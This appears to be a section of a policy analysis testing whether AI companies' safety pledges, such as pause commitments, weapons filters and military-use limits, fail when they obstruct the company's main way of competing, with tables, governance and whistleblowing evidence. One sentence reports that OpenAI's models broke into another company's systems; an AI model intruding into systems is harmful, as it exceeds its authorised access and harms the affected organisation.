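Two questions from the wartime comparison also apply to the promises AI companies have made. One is whether a limit obstructs the organization's preferred way of winning, and the other is whether a rival has already broken it.

A frontier developer prefers to win by training and releasing models at or near the highest capability. Anthropic and OpenAI put this belief in writing years before most of the decisions below, while there is less evidence for Google and Meta. In the table, a promise counts as obstructing this strategy if keeping it could delay the company's leading models or take computing power from them. The third column shows whether a rival had broken the same limit before the company changed course, or by early December 2026 if the company never did. Question marks show doubtful entries.

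| Commitment | Obstructs main way of competing | Rival had broken it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are late | Yes | No | Dropped |
| OpenAI: stop competing with a safety-minded rival close to AGI | Yes | No | Dropped (?) |
| OpenAI: a fifth of computing power for safety research | Yes (?) | No | Dropped |
| OpenAI: halt development at the Critical threshold | Yes | No | Kept (?) |
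| Google DeepMind: pause at its danger thresholds | Yes | No (?) | Weakened |
| Meta: pause at its danger thresholds | Yes | No (?) | Weakened |
| Anthropic: block help with biological and chemical weapons | No | Yes (?) | Kept |
| OpenAI: block help with biological weapons | No | Yes (?) | Kept |
| Anthropic: protect model weights from its own staff | No (?) | No | Weakened |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare | No | Yes (?) | Kept |
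| OpenAI: no military use | No | No | Weakened |
| Google: no weapons or abusive surveillance | No (?) | No (?) | Dropped |
| White House signatories: report what models can do | No | No | Kept |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta: publish a safety framework | No | Yes | Kept |

The doubtful entries need some explanation:

- The Future of Life Institute counts OpenAI among four companies that weakened their pledges to pause. But OpenAI is the only one of the four known to have applied such a pledge to a real model, and in August 2026 it largely did what it had promised. Counting the pledge as kept is the less favorable choice for the cultural theory.
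- OpenAI left its offer to stop competing out of its 2026 principles but never formally withdrew it.
- The computing pledge took chips that product teams wanted, but it did not require OpenAI to delay anything.
- Strict controls on staff can slow research, so the promise to protect weights from insiders may have obstructed Anthropic's strategy. Difficulty is another explanation. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that some colleagues thought even sophisticated employees with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights. He considers that goal unrealistic for the time the company had.
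- By 2025 Google's executives were linking national security work to leadership in AI, so its weapons pledge may have become more of an obstacle than it was in 2018.
- xAI published no safety report with Grok 4, but nobody showed that the model was dangerous. Google had dropped limits similar to Anthropic's military ones a year before Anthropic refused to drop its own.

### How well the theory does

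Companies kept one of the six promises that obstructed their main way of competing and five of the eight that did not. The cultural theory predicts that only the obstructing promises fail, which is right in ten of the 14 cases. Guessing that every promise fails would be right in eight, so the theory does better by two cases, as it did in the wartime table. If the outcomes were shuffled at random, at most one of the six obstructing promises would be kept about 12 percent of the time.

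Even this modest result depends on which promises are in the table. The last two required almost no sacrifice from the companies, and without them the theory is right in eight of 12 cases, no better than guessing that every promise fails. Changing three of the doubtful entries in the theory's favor would raise its score to 13 of 14, and changing two the other way would lower it to eight. A researcher who already knew the outcomes could easily choose the favorable readings without noticing.

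Reciprocity does much worse, with two correct predictions. No rival had clearly broken the same limit before any of the eight failures, and companies kept four promises even though a rival had apparently broken the same limit. But companies see little of each other's work, so some entries marked "No" may mean only that nobody noticed a break.

Expectations about rivals did matter. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The table's third column does not capture such expectations because it records only what competitors had already done.

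### Promises about side activities

Britain and Germany left their gas unused partly because their armies did not want to fight with it. The cultural theory implies that an AI company's promises about side activities should outlast its promises to delay training or release, even if its staff care a great deal about safety.

Anthropic fits the prediction fairly well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. About two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its weapons filters and military limits.

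The pattern almost disappears at OpenAI, which kept one of three obstructing promises and one of two others.

Military work accounts for most of the remaining failures. It was a side activity for both Google and OpenAI, but both came to want it. Google won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, so its interest was visible well before it dropped its pledge. No frontier developer, by contrast, wants customers who are trying to make biological weapons. The comparison with gas therefore works better for things a company doesn't want to do than for side activities in general. This narrower version of the theory needs evidence, dating from before the promise came under pressure, of what the company wanted. Otherwise "it wanted to" would explain any broken promise.

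How long a commitment lasted is a weak test of the theory. Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, and Anthropic's promise to pause lasted two years and five months, as the theory would suggest. But OpenAI's offer to stop competing stood for about eight years, probably because no rival came close enough to AGI to test it.

### Cost or culture?

Promises that obstruct a company's core business are usually also its most expensive, so the simpler theory that companies abandon promises when they cost too much makes nearly the same predictions.

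Karnofsky gives some support to the simpler theory. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because burdensome rules with small benefits provoke resentment and tempt staff to follow their letter but not their spirit. But he also thinks it would be a bad idea on the merits for Anthropic to slow down on its own, and he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. Anthropic, in its policy, attributes the same change to "a collective action problem". Karnofsky's view therefore depends on a belief about how the competition works as well as on how much a rule hurts the business.

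Separating the two explanations requires promises that were expensive but peripheral, or cheap but central. There are only a few:

- Anthropic's weapons filters are peripheral but took a great deal of work. According to Karnofsky, staff had to build them into production systems, keep them fast and cheap, answer customers whose harmless requests they blocked, rule on exemptions, and work with the other companies that serve Claude. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but Anthropic kept the filters.
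- Anthropic's military limits were peripheral too, and they exposed the company to billions of dollars in threatened penalties. It kept them.
- OpenAI's offer to stop competing was central and had cost nothing in eight years. The company left it out of its new principles anyway.
- Google's weapons pledge was peripheral and fairly cheap at first, but Google dropped it.

The first three cases favor culture over cost, but each has another explanation. The filters were expensive but never stopped a release. Anthropic defended its military limits as a matter of values rather than strategy, but it could hope the courts would block the penalties. OpenAI may have expected its offer to become expensive as rivals got closer to AGI. The fourth case fits neither theory well unless Google expected defense work to become much more valuable.

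The wartime evidence was stronger here because similar organizations, such as the RAF and the Luftwaffe, had different beliefs. Leading AI companies appear to differ much less. According to Semafor, the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development alone without help from regulators. If every company believes this, culture might explain why they all weaken their promises to pause, but it can't predict which will do so first.

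The companies also supply most of the estimates of what keeping a commitment would require. For example, outsiders can hardly check Karnofsky's forecast of how long Anthropic would have had to pause to secure its model weights. A company's culture may already have shaped such estimates, as the RAF's culture shaped its bombing estimates in 1940.

### Who can overrule the engineers?

Legro's idea of organizational salience applies only partly to companies. The researchers who train and test the models have most of the expertise, and the issues are extremely complex. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little risk of helping people make weapons. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A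 board that disagreed with the staff on such a question would have little evidence to rely on.

Anthropic faced less time pressure than leaders did in war. Karnofsky pushed for the company's new policy for about a year, whereas Churchill's cabinet decided within days to bomb Germany. If salience worked as Legro describes, a board with so much time should have relied less on the company's own beliefs. But the board may simply have agreed with the staff. One member publicly defended the new version as more flexible than tying the company "to the mast".

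Formal powers inside the companies are uneven. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and reviews major contracts. This officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no stated veto.

Other companies describe fewer checks in their documents. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 frameworks earned no points for internal audit, and that only Anthropic's described a role like an executive risk officer in detail. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its safety advisers. The institute could not tell which part of Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent.

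Investors can reward speed or caution through the share price, but they usually know less about a model's dangers than the board does.

Governments can overrule a company, as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. They can also use that power against restraint, as when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on military use. Government experts are at less of a disadvantage to companies in cybersecurity and weapons, which they already study, than in judging how fast AI research is accelerating. The theory would therefore predict that a company's own beliefs matter most in decisions about automated AI research.

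### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Britain and Germany each had one main rival to watch, but a limit on frontier AI has to survive among many companies. If five companies each independently keep a promise with probability 0.9, the probability that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, compared with 0.81 for two companies. Raising the probability for all five to 0.9 would require each company to be about 98 percent reliable.

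Treating the companies as independent is a simplification, because they influence each other. If shared beliefs led all five to keep or break the promise together, the chance of full compliance could be as high as 0.9, but any failure would then involve every company. The harm from one company's failure also depends on the danger. A company without weapons filters can undermine everyone else's filters, while a late safety report does little damage.

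Unlike soldiers, employees can resign and work for a competitor. The threat of resignations gives them influence, as Google's employees showed in 2018. But when the unhappiest people leave, those who remain may agree with each other more. Trenchard's RAF similarly became more uniform by keeping officers who shared his views.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are young and still led by founders, so it is hard to tell a shared culture from the leader's opinions. Those opinions can change, as Demis Hassabis's did on military work. The German navy's attachment to submarines was older and did not depend on one person.

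Verification is also weaker. A torpedoed liner was public news within a day, even though governments disputed who had sunk it. A rival may never learn that a company skipped a test or gave a risky model to its own engineers. Changes to written policies can also be hard to judge. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification, and they point out that outsiders need a record of changes and reasons to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. They also warn that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could lower their standards together. Retaliation is a weak deterrent because none of this would happen in public, as an air raid does.

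### What is known about culture inside AI companies

Much of the public evidence comes from people who have left the companies. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, describes safety researchers publicly quitting OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, describes a resignation that September and reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the researcher's warning. Their support suggests that there is real disagreement within Anthropic and that employees feel able to express it. Neither report shows how common the departing researchers' views are, because neither compares them with the views of a sample of people who stayed.

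OpenAI's disputes have been more hostile. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three former employees say the company punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true, and the public record does not settle the dispute.

David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is more useful for the cultural theory. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach that guarantees periodic failures.

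Robinson's claim is about how OpenAI thinks it succeeds, and it agrees with Sam Altman's own praise of iterative deployment. It might also explain why OpenAI kept its promise at the Critical threshold. A company that learns from failures would be most ready to slow down after one, and OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems. But Robinson wrote after those events, so his account did not predict them.

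Research on whistleblowing covers more people. The AI Whistleblower Initiative interviewed current and former insiders for *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

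A company can have a policy that protects whistleblowers while its employees are afraid to use it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies answered that they protected people who reported concerns in good faith. According to the institute's 2026 index, Meta's policy is reasonable, but the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Information reports that until 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign such agreements to keep their vested shares, and that one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

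AIWI has also compared six cases with publicly named whistleblowers. All six people tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. At Microsoft, for example, Shane Jones warned that an image generator could produce violent and sexualized pictures. Microsoft updated some safety features but never withdrew the generator. Named cases are probably the ones that attracted the most attention, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens when someone raises a concern.

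A larger survey that AIWI has designed with Coventry University may help. It covers barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. To screen out impostors, it includes questions about workplace details that only insiders should be able to answer. Participants don't have to name their employer, which protects them but could make it hard to compare companies.

### Measuring culture before the outcome

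Nearly all of this research measures safety culture, particularly whether people can raise concerns. Testing the cultural theory requires measuring how people think their company wins.

A survey could get closer to that by asking employees to rank what their company would be most reluctant to give up, such as having the most capable model, releasing first, keeping customers' trust or doing safety research. It could also ask what would happen to the company's mission if a rival got a year ahead. Comparing the answers of junior engineers and senior managers would show whether both groups hold the belief or only the leaders do.

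Evidence about spending, promotions and the training of new employees would help check the answers. Some of this evidence becomes public through share offerings and lawsuits such as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Two people who did not know what had happened to each promise could then separately judge which promises obstructed the company's strategy, and publish their scores and disagreements.

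Researchers could fairly test the theory on some current promises if they recorded their predictions now. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and it has promised to keep its weapons filters and give outside evaluators access. The wait hinders its main way of competing far more than the other two promises do, so the theory predicts that Anthropic will weaken the wait first. If Anthropic keeps the wait while a close rival gains on it, but cuts back the filters or the evaluators' access, the theory will have failed.
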